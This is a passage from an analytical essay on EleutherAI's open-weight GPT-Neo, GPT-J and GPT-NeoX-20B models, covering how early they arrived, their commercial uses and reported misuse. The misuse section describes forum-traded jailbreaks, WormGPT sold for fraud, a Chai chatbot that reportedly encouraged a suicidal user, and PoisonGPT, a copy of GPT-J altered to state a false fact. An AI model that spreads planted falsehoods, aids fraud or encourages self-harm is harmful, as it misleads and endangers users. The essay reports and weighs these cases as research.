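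These counts are for people who could use a model under any licence. A company that wanted to sell a product would have waited longer. Meta licensed LLaMA and every size of OPT for noncommercial use only. The legal position of the Fairseq models is less clear. Facebook AI Research had put its toolkit under the MIT licence, with a note that the licence "applies to the pre-trained models as well", but it wrote that note before the 2021 models existed. Its description of those models gives their intended use as "for research purposes only". That statement is not necessarily a legal restriction, but a cautious company would probably have avoided the models.

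If it did, the next option was BLOOM in July 2022. BLOOM's full version is about the size of GPT-3, far too big for one or two graphics cards. Its smaller versions run on modest hardware, but their training was split among 46 languages. The 7.1-billion-parameter version was probably better than GPT-Neo in English and slightly worse than GPT-J. The first small English model that was clearly as good as GPT-J and clearly free for commercial use seems to have been MPT-7B, which the start-up MosaicML released in May 2023.

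| Months until an equivalent from another group | Any licence | Commercial use clearly allowed | Commercial use allowed, and runs on one or two graphics cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 9 | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-J | 6 | 13 | 23 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0 to 3 | 5 | 15 |

If the MIT licence covered the Fairseq models, the commercial figures fall to nine months for GPT-Neo, six for GPT-J and possibly none for GPT-NeoX-20B.

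The figures for the three models overlap, so they shouldn't be added together. Without EleutherAI, English-speaking users would have had GPT-2, the T5 family and perhaps Megatron-11B until December 2021, and Meta's models after that. GPT-J therefore did the most to change what people could use. GPT-NeoX-20B did the least, although it was the largest of the series and had the most elaborate public justification.

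### What counts as equally good

Black and colleagues gave two different answers about whether GPT-NeoX-20B beat the 13-billion-parameter Fairseq model. In February 2022 they wrote that on language tasks their model was "on par with or marginally worse than FairSeq 13B".

By April, Black and colleagues had counted 32 results, with their model ahead on 22, behind on four and level within the margin of error on six. A difference in the tests helps explain why this count was more favourable than their February judgement. The February judgement rests on tests without worked examples in the prompt, while the April count includes tests with five examples, from which EleutherAI's models gained far more than Meta's. GPT-NeoX-20B would have been an improvement for users who planned to put examples in the prompt, but others might have noticed no difference.

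The estimate for GPT-J also depends on the task. On HellaSwag, GPT-J trailed the 6.7-billion Fairseq model by three standard deviations without examples and by six with examples. On LAMBADA, EleutherAI's models led by about as much, and Black and colleagues could not explain why. Given five examples, GPT-J improved by 5.3 points on average and the Fairseq model by half a point. GPT-J was also consistently better at arithmetic. For someone who cared about arithmetic or learning from examples, six months is too short an estimate, and a comparable model may not have arrived until OPT, eleven months after GPT-J.

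The Pile also contains a large amount of program code, while FAIR lists only books, news, Wikipedia and web text as training material for the Fairseq models. Without EleutherAI's models, a programmer would probably have had to wait for a comparable one until March 2022, when the software company Salesforce published its CodeGen models, which it had trained partly on the Pile.

Counting T5-style models shortens the wait for a comparable release. For answering set questions, T0 cuts the wait after GPT-J to four months, even if the alternative must allow commercial use. UL2, which was the same size as GPT-NeoX-20B, cuts the wait for a commercially usable alternative to that model from five months to three.

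### Why the count can mislead

The method assumes that EleutherAI did not influence when other groups released their models. The true wait would have been longer than the count if some groups published because EleutherAI had, and shorter if some held off because EleutherAI had already met the need.

BLOOM is the most likely case of influence. It was built by BigScience, an open collaboration of more than 1,200 registered participants started by Hugging Face and French NLP researchers. In *BLOOM*, Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) name EleutherAI as the only non-corporate group outside China that was developing large language models before BigScience began. Four people who wrote the GPT-NeoX-20B paper, including Stella Biderman, are also listed as BLOOM contributors. Because BigScience had a French public grant of time on the Jean Zay supercomputer, it might well have built its model without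 them, but perhaps not as soon.

The reasons BigScience and Meta gave for publishing do not depend on EleutherAI. For BigScience, Le Scao and colleagues object that a few rich organisations build most large models and keep many of them from the public. They argue that this has shut out most researchers and left most models trained mainly on English, so they wanted to build a large multilingual model and record how a big collaboration made it. In Meta's *OPT* (2022), Zhang, Roller and colleagues complain that researchers without full access cannot study how these models work, which slows progress on bias, toxicity and robustness. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) adds a commitment to open science and a wish to bring more voices into the debate on responsible use. Both groups also chose a size within a billion parameters of GPT-3's. They were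 responding to OpenAI, and would have had at least as much reason to do so if EleutherAI had released nothing.

Launch announcements are weak evidence of motive, since a company is unlikely to write that it hopes to undercut a competitor. Meta presented OPT as a research tool and called the technology "premature for commercial deployment". Yet Joelle Pineau, who advised the project, acknowledges a lot of interest inside Meta in using the model commercially, in an article reproduced in BINUS University's *Meta’s Challenge to OpenAI* (2022). Meta's earlier conduct is better evidence. It had put Megatron-11B online before EleutherAI was founded, so it did not need EleutherAI's example to publish weights.

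A university group or start-up considering a six-billion-parameter model in 2021 could have decided against training it because GPT-J was available, though nobody can list the models that were dropped for this reason. Meta hoped that sharing OPT would reduce the need for others to build huge models from scratch, IEEE Spectrum reported, and Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated attempts to replicate a model of GPT-3's size would increase the field's energy use. EleutherAI's backers might also have found someone else to support. CoreWeave would still have wanted an open model for its customers if the volunteers had turned it down.

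The six-month figure for GPT-J is probably the most reliable, because it depends on the Fairseq models, which Meta trained for a study of something else. The commercial figures are less reliable. The 13-month figure depends on BLOOM, where EleutherAI's influence is most visible, and the 23-month figure holds only if no start-up would have filled such an obvious gap sooner.

### Well-funded actors and everyone else

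In June 2021 EleutherAI argued that trying to keep this technology from well-funded actors was futile, and the record supports that. Within 19 months of the GPT-3 paper, Huawei, Naver, AI21 Labs, DeepMind, and Microsoft with Nvidia had each announced a model larger than GPT-3. None needed EleutherAI's weights, and all five models came before GPT-NeoX-20B.

But these companies had money and staff to spare, so their success is weak evidence about what anyone else could do. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier is 85 percent confident that for two years nobody built a model of GPT-3's class without backing from a company with more than $10 million in resources. That supports the claim about rich actors but undermines EleutherAI's further claim that "just about anyone" could do it.

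People with little money depended on what others gave away or sold cheaply. In the second half of 2021 they could pay for OpenAI's API, which had a waiting list until November, and accept its conditions. They could also run GPT-2, fine-tune a T5 model or, from December, download the Fairseq models. The hobbyist group KoboldAI later converted the Fairseq models to work with Hugging Face's widely used software, and Hugging Face shows about a thousand downloads of *fairseq dense 6.7B* in a single month, so hobbyists would probably have adopted these models without GPT-J.

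OPT-175B was much harder to get than the smaller OPT models, which did not require case-by-case approval. By late July 2022, more than 4,500 people and institutions had requested access and Meta had granted it to 668 entities, according to Meta AI's *Applications of Meta's OPT-175B* (2022). Staff reviewed each request by hand and favoured applicants with earlier publications, an address at a university or industrial laboratory, and a detailed research plan, so independent researchers without these had lower priority. Running the model also required 16 data-centre GPUs.

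How long poorly funded users would have waited depends on whether they would have obeyed the licences. A fraudster with one good graphics card could have ignored them and had a similar model about six months after GPT-J's release. A two-person company that followed them might have waited one or two years.

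## What did companies and hobbyists build with the models?

GPT-J was small enough for people with one good graphics card to use. A computer runs a language model at a useful speed only if all the weights fit in its graphics cards' memory. The memory needed is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. Full precision takes four bytes per weight, but two are enough to run a model with almost no change in its output.

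| Model | Parameters | At four bytes | At two bytes | At one byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 11 GB | 5.4 GB | 2.7 GB |
| GPT-J | 6.1 billion | 24 GB | 12 GB | 6 GB |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20.1 billion | 80 GB | 40 GB | 20 GB |
| A model of GPT-3's size | 175 billion | 700 GB | 350 GB | 175 GB |

At two bytes per parameter, GPT-J takes up half of a 24-gigabyte consumer graphics card, and GPT-NeoX-20B needs two cards. Hugging Face lists 48 gigabytes of memory for loading GPT-J, twice the model's size at four bytes per parameter, because the software briefly holds two copies. Users could avoid needing that much memory by loading the model at two bytes per parameter, as the sample code does for NovelAI's *Genji-JP 6B*, a Japanese storytelling model made from GPT-J.

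A running model also needs memory for the text it is processing. For every token, GPT-J stores two lists of 4,096 numbers in each of its 28 layers, or about 0.46 megabytes at two bytes per number. It can process at most 2,048 tokens at once, so a story of that length adds a little under one gigabyte. One 24-gigabyte card can therefore hold GPT-J and at most about a dozen such stories. A small company could afford to serve the public this way.

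Storing each weight in one byte halves the space again. A byte has only 256 possible values, so the software divides a group of weights by a scaling factor and rounds the results to whole numbers. It multiplies them by the same factor when it needs the weights. The rounding reduces accuracy somewhat, but GPT-J then fits on an 8-gigabyte card and GPT-NeoX-20B on a 24-gigabyte one, with little room to spare.

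Fine-tuning takes much more memory than running a model. The usual method keeps four numbers for every weight: the weight itself, the adjustment computed from the latest examples, and two running averages that steady the training. At four bytes each, these take up about 98 gigabytes for GPT-J. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this by freezing the original weights, which are mostly stored in large grids. For a grid *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers, LoRA trains two thin grids instead, *B* with 4,096 rows and *r* columns, and *A* with *r* rows and 4,096 columns. The model then uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*.

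If *r* is 8, the two thin grids contain a total of 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many as *W*. Doing this for two grids in each of GPT-J's layers leaves about 3.7 million numbers to train, or 0.06 percent of the model. The resulting fine-tune is a file of less than ten megabytes, which hobbyists can share separately from GPT-J. LoRA can make only a restricted kind of change to each grid, but that is often enough to teach a model a style or a format.

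### AI Dungeon and OpenAI's content rules

Much of the early demand for EleutherAI's models came from people who wanted to write fiction. In AI Dungeon, a game by the Utah start-up Latitude, a player types what a character does and a language model writes what happens next. The game launched in December 2019 on GPT-2, whose weights were public, and added GPT-3 through OpenAI's API in July 2020, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021). OpenAI presented the game as an example of what its technology could do.

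In April 2021 OpenAI found that some players were generating sexual stories about children and told Latitude to act at once. Latitude turned on a filter, which players said could be triggered by phrases like "8-year-old laptop", and planned to have staff read the private stories it flagged. Many players revolted, including some who agreed with the rule's aim. Latitude later explained in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* that OpenAI had let it choose between quickly building its own filter and adopting OpenAI's, which also blocked the fantasy violence common in adventure games. It admitted that its rushed filter had led to wrongful bans, and it stopped the manual checks in August 2021.

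The dispute is a good illustration of why a company might want weights. OpenAI changed the terms for a product that was already running, and Latitude believed that it risked losing the service altogether. The holder of a downloaded copy of GPT-J faces no such risk, though a host or payment company can still impose conditions of its own. (Whether freedom from OpenAI's supervision also led to harm is a separate question.)

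Latitude at first sent the requests that OpenAI's filter blocked to its own models, according to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, which does not identify them. For its better models it turned to another closed supplier, AI21 Labs, which sold access through an API and kept its weights private. In AI21 Labs' *How Latitude scaled production of their gaming worlds while reducing costs* (2022), Latitude's head of product gives OpenAI's limits on violence as a reason for moving. The game began with AI21's 178-billion-parameter model and later switched to a cheaper, faster one with 17 billion parameters, which Latitude judged better than GPT-J or Curie. This ranking comes from a supplier's account of a satisfied customer, but it is consistent with the benchmark results.

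Latitude, which makes AI Dungeon, used GPT-J for Griffin, the model available to all players, including those who paid nothing. Its undated roadmap lists a "New Griffin (a fine-tuned GPT-J model)" among recent changes. The switch probably began in the second half of 2021, because a CoreWeave page that describes it as under way also quotes EleutherAI calling GPT-J its largest model to date. CoreWeave, which hosted the game, claims that Latitude cut its costs by 75 percent and its response times by half. It is unclear how much of this came from using a smaller model and how much from changing hosts, but NovelAI reported the same 75 percent saving from changing hosts alone.

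### NovelAI

NovelAI, a subscription service for writing stories with a language model, launched at almost the same time as the filter dispute. Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content* dates Latitude's filter to 26 April 2021, and CoreWeave puts NovelAI's launch in late April. NovelAI offered encrypted stories and freedom of expression, and it let newcomers load old files and pick up where they had stopped. It was probably courting AI Dungeon's unhappy players. Wes Brown, an engineer who joined the project, recalls in a retrospective by EleutherAI that he was looking for alternatives to existing AI storytellers when he loaded GPT-Neo onto a small computer at home.

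NovelAI's first model, Calliope, was a fine-tuned GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters. NovelAI explains that Calliope was in use only briefly because EleutherAI released GPT-J just as the service came out of private testing. The company had a first version of Sigurd, its fine-tune of GPT-J, ready on 16 June 2021, within two weeks of GPT-J's release. NovelAI's *Models* gives the size of the fine-tuning as 300 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the text EleutherAI used for pretraining. Sigurd was fine-tuned on novels and short stories.

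CoreWeave, a supplier to NovelAI, reports that the service reached 40,000 registered users and more than 10,000 paying subscribers within about three months. Authors were the largest group, followed by people playing text adventures and people who wanted company. These figures suggest a modest business, but GPT-J was central to it. NovelAI also made Genji, its Japanese model, from GPT-J, according to the model's own page. NovelAI's list of models instead describes Genji as a descendant of a later system and dates its release to November 2022, nine months after its first update. The real date is probably November 2021, before the later system existed, so the model's own page is more believable.

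NovelAI's later system, Euterpe, released in January 2022, was a fine-tune of Meta's 13-billion-parameter Fairseq model. Meta had released that model only weeks earlier and described it as being for research, but NovelAI sold a product based on it. This is evidence that, without GPT-J, at least one small company would not have waited for a model with clear commercial terms, such as BLOOM or MPT-7B. For NovelAI, GPT-J's head start over the Meta-based alternative was about seven months.

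GPT-NeoX-20B mattered less to NovelAI. The company released Krake, its fine-tune of that model, on 11 March 2022, a month after EleutherAI published the weights. Krake was larger than Euterpe but slower, and it didn't work with the company's updated "modules", small add-ons that users trained on texts of their choice. NovelAI has since retired Krake but still offers the older, smaller Euterpe and Sigurd.

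### Chai's chatbots and the hobbyists behind them

Chai Research runs an app in which people talk with chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes the company's experiments on a version of GPT-J fine-tuned on novels and other literature. Chai had earlier tried training on ordinary dialogue and found that it made the bot bland. The claim of "millions" of daily users is Chai's own.

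Chai took its fine-tuned model from lit-6B, which someone had posted on Hugging Face under the name hakurei. PromptLayer's *lit-6B* lists two gigabytes of training text, including light novels (short Japanese-style popular fiction), erotica and older books from Project Gutenberg. The model also lets users steer its output with notes about genre or style in the prompt. The licences allowed a hobbyist to fine-tune a volunteer group's model, and allowed Chai, a company with a very large audience, to build on the result.

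Irvine and colleagues wanted to keep people talking for longer, so they used chat logs to train a second, smaller model to predict whether a reply would lead the user to continue. The chatbot then wrote several replies to each message, four in their first tests, and the app showed only the one with the highest score. In live tests on groups of about 10,000 users, the method lengthened the average conversation by up to 70 percent and increased the share of users who came back by more than 30 percent. The comparison was with the same GPT-J chatbot without the selection step, so these figures don't establish whether a different base model would have done as well. They also measure attention, not benefit to the user. Leahy had named "chatbot addiction" as one of the harms such models could already cause when GPT-NeoX-20B came out.

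*Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that Chai was still using models of GPT-J's size. For each reply, Chai's app chose at random among its own six-billion-parameter model, a community chat model called Pygmalion 6B, and Vicuna 13B, a descendant of Meta's LLaMA. Lu and colleagues do not state which model either six-billion-parameter model was built on, but GPT-J seems likely for both, given their size and Chai's earlier work. Each of the three models alone held users' attention less well than OpenAI's GPT-3.5, but the random mixture held it better.

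The result is interesting but weaker than it looks as a comparison between small and large models, because Chai had fine-tuned the small models for conversation and used its selection method on them, and it doesn't describe doing the same for GPT-3.5. The difference in computation is easier to accept. On average, a reply from the mixture took 1.4 times as much computation as one from Pygmalion, while a GPT-3.5 reply took 29.2 times as much. The second figure is just 175 billion parameters divided by six billion, assuming GPT-3.5 was as large as GPT-3. That gap would matter a great deal to a company that has to pay for every message of a free chat app.

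Pygmalion and lit-6B belonged to a wider hobby of making models for fiction and role-play. KoboldAI, the group that converted the Fairseq models, also made software for writing stories with a model on the user's own computer. These hobbyists used donated or rented hardware and shared their results for free. They cared about style, the absence of content filters and whether a model could run at home, which benchmarks like HellaSwag don't measure.

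### Hosted copies

Most businesses do not want to maintain graphics cards, and several uses of EleutherAI's models went through an API. GooseAI, a joint venture of CoreWeave and NovelAI's parent company Anlatan, sold access to open models and charged by the request. It offered GPT-NeoX-20B on 2 February 2022, a week before the public could download the weights, which EleutherAI had trained on computers donated by CoreWeave. In *NLP as a Service*, CoreWeave promised savings of more than 70 percent to customers who changed a single line of code, while another of its announcements promised "up to 70%". Neither announcement shows that the cheaper model was good enough for the customer's task.

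GooseAI's launch was also in tension with EleutherAI's advice. The Decoder reported that the group called GPT-NeoX-20B a research object and warned against using it in a finished product without careful testing. EleutherAI pointed people to GooseAI to try the model. That referral was consistent with the advice, since trying a model is part of testing it, but once anybody could pay to connect the model to an app, the advice couldn't stop them from skipping the testing.

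For a customer, GooseAI was much like OpenAI, since it ran the model and could change its prices or rules. But the model's weights were public, so if GooseAI had raised its prices, another company could have offered exactly the same model, whereas OpenAI's customers could change suppliers only by changing models.

### Dolly and the value of owning a model

The models fine-tuned for fiction still worked by continuing a text, as GPT-J did. By early 2023 ChatGPT had led people to expect a model to follow instructions, which GPT-J did badly. On 24 March 2023 the data company Databricks showed that a little extra training could change this. *Hello Dolly* (Conover, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company fine-tuned GPT-J on about 50,000 questions and answers from Alpaca, a Stanford project, in 30 minutes on one machine. Databricks called the result Dolly. When asked to write a tweet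 announcing Dolly, the original GPT-J produced rambling text about preparing data for a different program, while Dolly wrote a tweet.

Databricks' chief executive told VentureBeat that fine-tuning Dolly took "30 bucks, one server and three hours" (*Databricks debuts ChatGPT-like Dolly, a clone any enterprise can own*, 2023). The difference from the 30-minute figure may reflect different runs or machines. *Dolly Replication*, someone's notes on repeating the experiment, gives six hours on two workstation graphics cards. By any of these figures, fine-tuning took far less time than the five weeks EleutherAI had needed to pretrain GPT-J, and Conover and colleagues wrote that Dolly would have been impossible without EleutherAI.

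Conover and colleagues also suggested that much of ChatGPT's apparent advantage came from its instruction data rather than from a larger or better base model. They support this with a handful of sample answers and no scores. They claim that their tuned GPT-J follows instructions better, but explicitly not that the quality of its text improved, and it still has only the knowledge of the original GPT-J.

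Databricks promoted open models to companies, many of which hold their most valuable information in private records and may not want to send it to a supplier's servers. Companies may also prefer their own balance of quality, cost and behaviour. EleutherAI's licence allowed commercial use, but the first Dolly's training data might not have. Stanford had generated the data, known as Alpaca, with an OpenAI model, and OpenAI's terms prohibited using its output to develop competing models. Databricks fixed this on 12 April with Dolly 2.0. Willison (2023) reports that 5,000 employees helped to write its 15,000 training examples and that its base was a 12-billion-parameter model from Pythia, EleutherAI's newer series.

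When Databricks built the first Dolly, LLaMA had been out for a month and was a better model than GPT-J. But LLaMA's licence ruled out commercial use, and MPT-7B was not released until May. GPT-J, then almost two years old, was therefore the natural choice for a company promoting model ownership.

### What download counts can show

Hugging Face's monthly download counts can be a badly misleading measure of influence for the models in this section. Calliope had four downloads in one recorded month, and the copy of Dolly had thirteen. Calliope was once the only model in a commercial service, but NovelAI published its weights after retiring it, so Hugging Face began counting downloads only after that commercial use had ended.

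The 100,000 downloads that EleutherAI reported by July 2021 covered all of its models and can't be converted into a number of people. Chai needed to download lit-6B only once to serve everybody who used the app, and NovelAI's subscribers never downloaded anything. But a program that downloads a model each time it starts may add hundreds of downloads without any new users.

Counts of derivatives, the fine-tuned versions that other people post, have similar gaps. They include abandoned experiments and near-duplicates, and they give lit-6B the same weight as a fine-tune that nobody ever ran. They leave out models that companies keep private, which GPT-J's Apache licence permits. A large number of public derivatives shows that many people had the means to alter a model, but not how many made something useful or what they would have used without GPT-J.

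### Which uses needed the weights?

GooseAI's customers didn't need the weights, since they never had them. Neither did AI Dungeon's paying players, because Latitude could serve them through AI21. The need is less clear for Griffin, the game's free model. GPT-J was about as good as Curie, so Latitude could have gotten the same quality from an API, but GPT-J gave it control over the rules and probably a lower price. A free game depends on a low price, so some of its players might otherwise have had a worse model or fewer turns.

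Chai is a mixed case too. Its method of generating several replies and showing the best one needs only the model's outputs, which an API can provide, and Chai even ran GPT-3.5 in its app that way. But generating four replies to each message means paying for four, which favours a small model on rented GPUs. Chai had also started from a model that someone outside the company had fine-tuned on fiction and posted for anyone to use. A closed provider can let customers fine-tune its models, but they normally can't take the result elsewhere or share it with others.

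The case that builders needed the weights, rather than an API, is strongest for NovelAI, Dolly and people who wrote stories at home. NovelAI needed a model that it could adapt to fiction and that no supplier could withdraw over a user's story. Another permissive supplier might have been enough, and AI21 turned out to be more permissive than OpenAI about violence, but NovelAI would have had to trust it to stay that way. With Dolly, Databricks was selling customers the ability to own their model. No API would have let people run a model on a home computer, without an account or a record of their text on somebody else's server.

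The releases probably added little to what the public could do with generated text, but considerably widened who could decide how it was done. Both points bear on whether they sped up diffusion. NovelAI was not an entirely new capability, since AI Dungeon was using GPT-3 a year earlier. But the existing API was not a full substitute for it, because OpenAI's rules excluded much of what NovelAI's customers wanted.

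### How long the models stayed in use

| Product | Base model | In use from | Overtaken by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calliope (NovelAI) | GPT-Neo | first half of 2021 | GPT-J, June 2021 |
| Sigurd (NovelAI) | GPT-J | June 2021 | Fairseq 13B, January 2022 |
| Krake (NovelAI) | GPT-NeoX-20B | March 2022 | NovelAI's own models, May to July 2023 |
| Griffin (AI Dungeon) | GPT-J | about late 2021 | a Llama 2 model, early 2024 |
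| Dolly (Databricks) | GPT-J | March 2023 | Pythia 12B, April 2023 |

The dates vary so much because the companies wanted different things. NovelAI's subscribers paid for quality, and the company replaced GPT-J as its best model after seven months. In 2023 it trained its own models, using about 1.6 trillion tokens for the 13-billion-parameter Kayra, four times as much text as EleutherAI had used for GPT-J. It later fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 and a 355-billion-parameter Chinese model. Subscribers can still choose Sigurd, NovelAI's version of GPT-J, from a list of older models nearly five years after its release.

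AI Dungeon kept GPT-J much longer. *AI Versions and Updates* records a new fine-tune of Griffin, the game's GPT-J model, as late as 31 August 2023. MythoMax, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that hobbyists had tuned for storytelling, became available as a test that December. Latitude's *Making MythoMax the main free model in AI Dungeon* reports that six times as many players were using MythoMax or a similar new model as were using Griffin, and that players in preference tests picked MythoMax's replies 50 percent more often. Latitude made MythoMax the default for free players some time after 20 February 2024, when GPT-J was more than two and a half years old. Griffin remained available to players who liked it.

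By EleutherAI's own count, GPT-NeoX-20B had gone from the largest freely available model to a three-way tie for sixth largest by the end of 2022. The group decided that researchers no longer depended on it to train models for them. Small companies that needed a clear licence and a model that fitted on one GPU depended on EleutherAI somewhat longer, until around the middle of 2023.

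## Were the models used to do harm?

GPT-J users didn't have to follow OpenAI's rules, which attracted fiction writers but also left the model open to people with worse aims. Reports from 2022 and 2023 connect GPT-J with a bot that posted hate speech, a chatbot sold on a hacking forum, a man's death after long conversations with a companion app, and a doctored model that a security firm put online as a warning. How much of this harm the releases caused depends on what the same people could have done without them.

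### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as the risk that open-weight models create beyond that of closed models or older technology, such as web search. A model that repeats facts from Wikipedia adds very little. Kapoor and colleagues judge the marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable, because open image generators can learn to depict a particular person and users can easily get around the safeguards.

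"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" names the threat and the likely culprits, then asks how much of the harm already happens and what defences exist. It then considers the evidence that open models add to the harm, how easy the added harm is to defend against, and the assumptions behind the whole estimate. The paper applies these steps to seven published studies of misuse and finds six incomplete. Two of its 25 authors, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron, were at EleutherAI, and others were at Meta and Hugging Face, so it isn't a neutral source, but its finding on sexual images is unfavourable to open models.

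The estimate also depends on what the models are compared with. A comparison with an API measures the risk of publishing weights at all. A comparison with the other open models of the time measures the difference EleutherAI's own releases made, which may be nothing if the same person could have downloaded a substitute the same day.

### GPT-4chan

In May 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a YouTube channel, announced that he would fine-tune GPT-J on millions of posts from /pol/, a 4chan board known for hateful and extremist content. In June he used the model to run a bot that posted there without revealing that it was a program, and most users who replied did not know. He also put the model's weights on Hugging Face.

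Kilcher said that he wanted to see how the model behaved in a real setting and to start a debate about the ethics of such systems. Critics questioned both the experiment on people who had not agreed to it and the publication of a model that wrote racist and sexist abuse on request. More than 300 people signed a petition condemning the deployment. Hugging Face restricted and then disabled access to the model, and its chief executive took part in the public discussion, which was unusual.

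The bot probably added little to the hatred on /pol/, whose users had written its training text and were still posting similar material. The weights were more worrying, since someone could have used them to post in the same style elsewhere. A closed provider could probably have stopped the project, since constant abusive output is easy to notice and OpenAI had made AI Dungeon add a filter a year earlier. But Kilcher did not need GPT-J, because Meta's Fairseq models and the smaller OPT models were already available. Hugging Face could stop further downloads from its site, but it could not recall the copies people already had.

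### WormGPT

WormGPT was a paid chatbot that its seller advertised on HackForums in 2023 as an alternative to ChatGPT that "lets you do all sorts of illegal stuff". Krebs on Security (2023) traced it to a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, who said about 200 customers had paid. Licences cost 500 to 5,000 euros.

The evidence that WormGPT ran on GPT-J is decent, but it comes from people who had not examined the weights or who had something to sell. Security Affairs quotes the email security company SlashNext, which gained access to the tool and said it was based on GPT-J. Using a chat service doesn't reveal the model behind it, so SlashNext may have been repeating the seller's description. The developer told Krebs that the service had used the six-billion-parameter GPT-J since its launch, but he would not discuss where its models came from. He had no obvious reason to lie about this, since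 a seller who wanted to impress customers would have named something newer than a two-year-old model.

SlashNext got WormGPT to write an email pressing an account manager to pay a fraudulent invoice, and called the result "remarkably persuasive". The Record's *By criminals, for criminals* makes clear that this was the company's own experiment, in which nobody lost money. It is unknown how the 200 customers used their licences. In August the developer said he had blocked subjects such as ransomware and financial crime, but Krebs found him still promising forum users malware that antivirus programs would miss.

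Criminals wrote fraudulent emails long before language models existed, and spam filters apply to such emails whether a person or a model wrote them. Criminals could also use better models. IT Brew (2023) described WormGPT as less powerful than ChatGPT and noted reports that criminals used mainstream chatbots to personalise their messages. SlashNext had found forum users trading "jailbreaks", prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its rules, and WormGPT's own developer told Krebs that his product was no different from ChatGPT with a jailbreak.

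OpenAI could therefore have refused WormGPT's customers only some of the time. That would still have been useful, because a provider can close accounts and fix the weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit, and people would be unlikely to pay 500 euros for WormGPT if ChatGPT's refusals didn't hinder them. By mid-2023, however, GPT-J was easy to replace with LLaMA's leaked weights or MPT-7B.

### The death of a Chai user

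In late March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man in his thirties with two young children had died by suicide after talking for six weeks with Eliza, a chatbot on Chai's app. He had become extremely anxious about climate change. According to The Markup (2023), the chat logs La Libre reviewed show that he came to believe AI could solve the climate crisis and that the chatbot encouraged him when he expressed suicidal thoughts. His widow believes he would still be alive without the conversations, and DailyO reports that his psychiatrist agrees.

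They knew him, and the logs show a serious failure by the product. But suicide rarely has a single cause, and he was already in distress when the conversations began, so nobody can establish how much the chatbot contributed.

Press reports are inconsistent about which model the chatbot used. The Brussels Times blamed ChatGPT in its headline but named GPT-J in the article. Motherboard, Vice's technology section, described a model that Chai had fine-tuned from an open-source alternative to GPT-4, in a report that Zeus News reproduces. Chai's experiments on its fine-tuned GPT-J are better evidence, and they make it very probable that the chatbot's model was derived from GPT-J, though the exact version is unclear.

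Chai also decided much of the chatbot's behavior, and its app may already have been selecting replies to keep people talking. Chai ran the model on its own service, so it could have screened messages for signs of crisis. After the widow contacted the developers, the app began showing a message that pointed users who expressed suicidal thoughts to suicide prevention services. Vice's reporters still obtained dangerous answers, according to DailyO.

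If Chai had used a model behind an API, the company providing it could also have stepped in. This check would have been useful but unreliable, since OpenAI supplied AI Dungeon for nine months before acting on what players were writing. OpenAI's later chat models also had safety training that GPT-J lacked, and a model with such training might well have answered a man in crisis differently. Chai could instead have built its app on a Fairseq model, as NovelAI did with Euterpe, but this would not have made the app safer, because those models had no safety training either.

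### PoisonGPT

In 2023, Mithril Security, a company that sells security for AI systems, altered a copy of GPT-J to say that Yuri Gagarin was the first person to walk on the moon. The copy otherwise behaved almost normally, and the company uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name resembling EleutherAI's. Mithril Security's *PoisonGPT* describes a hypothetical school that downloads the model to teach history and unknowingly passes on the error. A press report in the AI Incident Database calls the exercise a "proof-of-concept and promotional stunt". Barracuda's *PoisonGPT* (2025) reports just over 40 downloads, treats the case as an experiment, and does not mention anyone who was misled.

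An API largely prevents this kind of deception because customers use the model on the developer's own servers, so there are no copies to confuse. The demonstration therefore identified a risk of open weights, but Mithril could have used almost any popular open model just as well. Public weights also allow a partial remedy, because a cautious user can compare a copy with EleutherAI's own files.

### EleutherAI's predictions

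In 2021 EleutherAI expected the most dangerous 1 percent of actors to do more than 99 percent of the damage from such technologies. These cases can't confirm or refute that, because a fair test would need damage estimates for at least a hundred actors. The record includes only four actors, one of which was staging a demonstration.

The cases bear on EleutherAI's premise that the people who matter would get a model whatever it did. Kilcher and WormGPT's developer were individuals who probably could not have paid to train a model like GPT-J, so they depended on somebody publishing one. Other groups had done so by the time the two acted, so EleutherAI's premise held for them, but for a different reason from the one it gave. The most serious of the four cases involved a company that meant no harm. EleutherAI's post was about bad actors, and its estimate did not include harm from carelessness.

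The four cases bear less on its argument that restricting models would not protect public debate, because none of them was a political campaign. GPT-4chan came closest, but it operated on a single board where the tone was already vile. WormGPT involved fraud, not propaganda, but it suggests that refusals by closed providers are an obstacle some people will pay to avoid. Restricting GPT-J alone would have been futile by 2023, but it might have made some difference in the second half of 2021.

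### What nobody counted

The known cases are probably a poor sample of misuse. Kilcher made a video about his bot, WormGPT's seller wanted customers, and Mithril wrote an article about its own stunt. Only the Belgian death became public through the victim's family. A fraudster who quietly ran GPT-J at home would have left almost no trace because, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, developers do not see what people do with downloaded weights. The victim of a fraudulent email can't tell whether a model wrote it, or which one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists tools for monitoring use after release as an unsolved problem.

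Incident databases do not fill the gap, since they draw heavily on press coverage and can repeat its errors. The OECD's entry on the Belgian death, *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice* (2023), names GPT-J in its summary but calls the chatbot "ChatGPT-based" in its explanation of why the case qualifies as an incident.

The available records are too poor to establish how many people misused EleutherAI's models, whether misuse was more common than among OpenAI's customers, or whether the releases increased fraud and propaganda. The short list of known cases doesn't show that harm was rare, because many small frauds, each with one victim, could easily have gone unnoticed. It is evidence against a catastrophe, which investigators would probably have traced to the model.

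### Deep Ignorance

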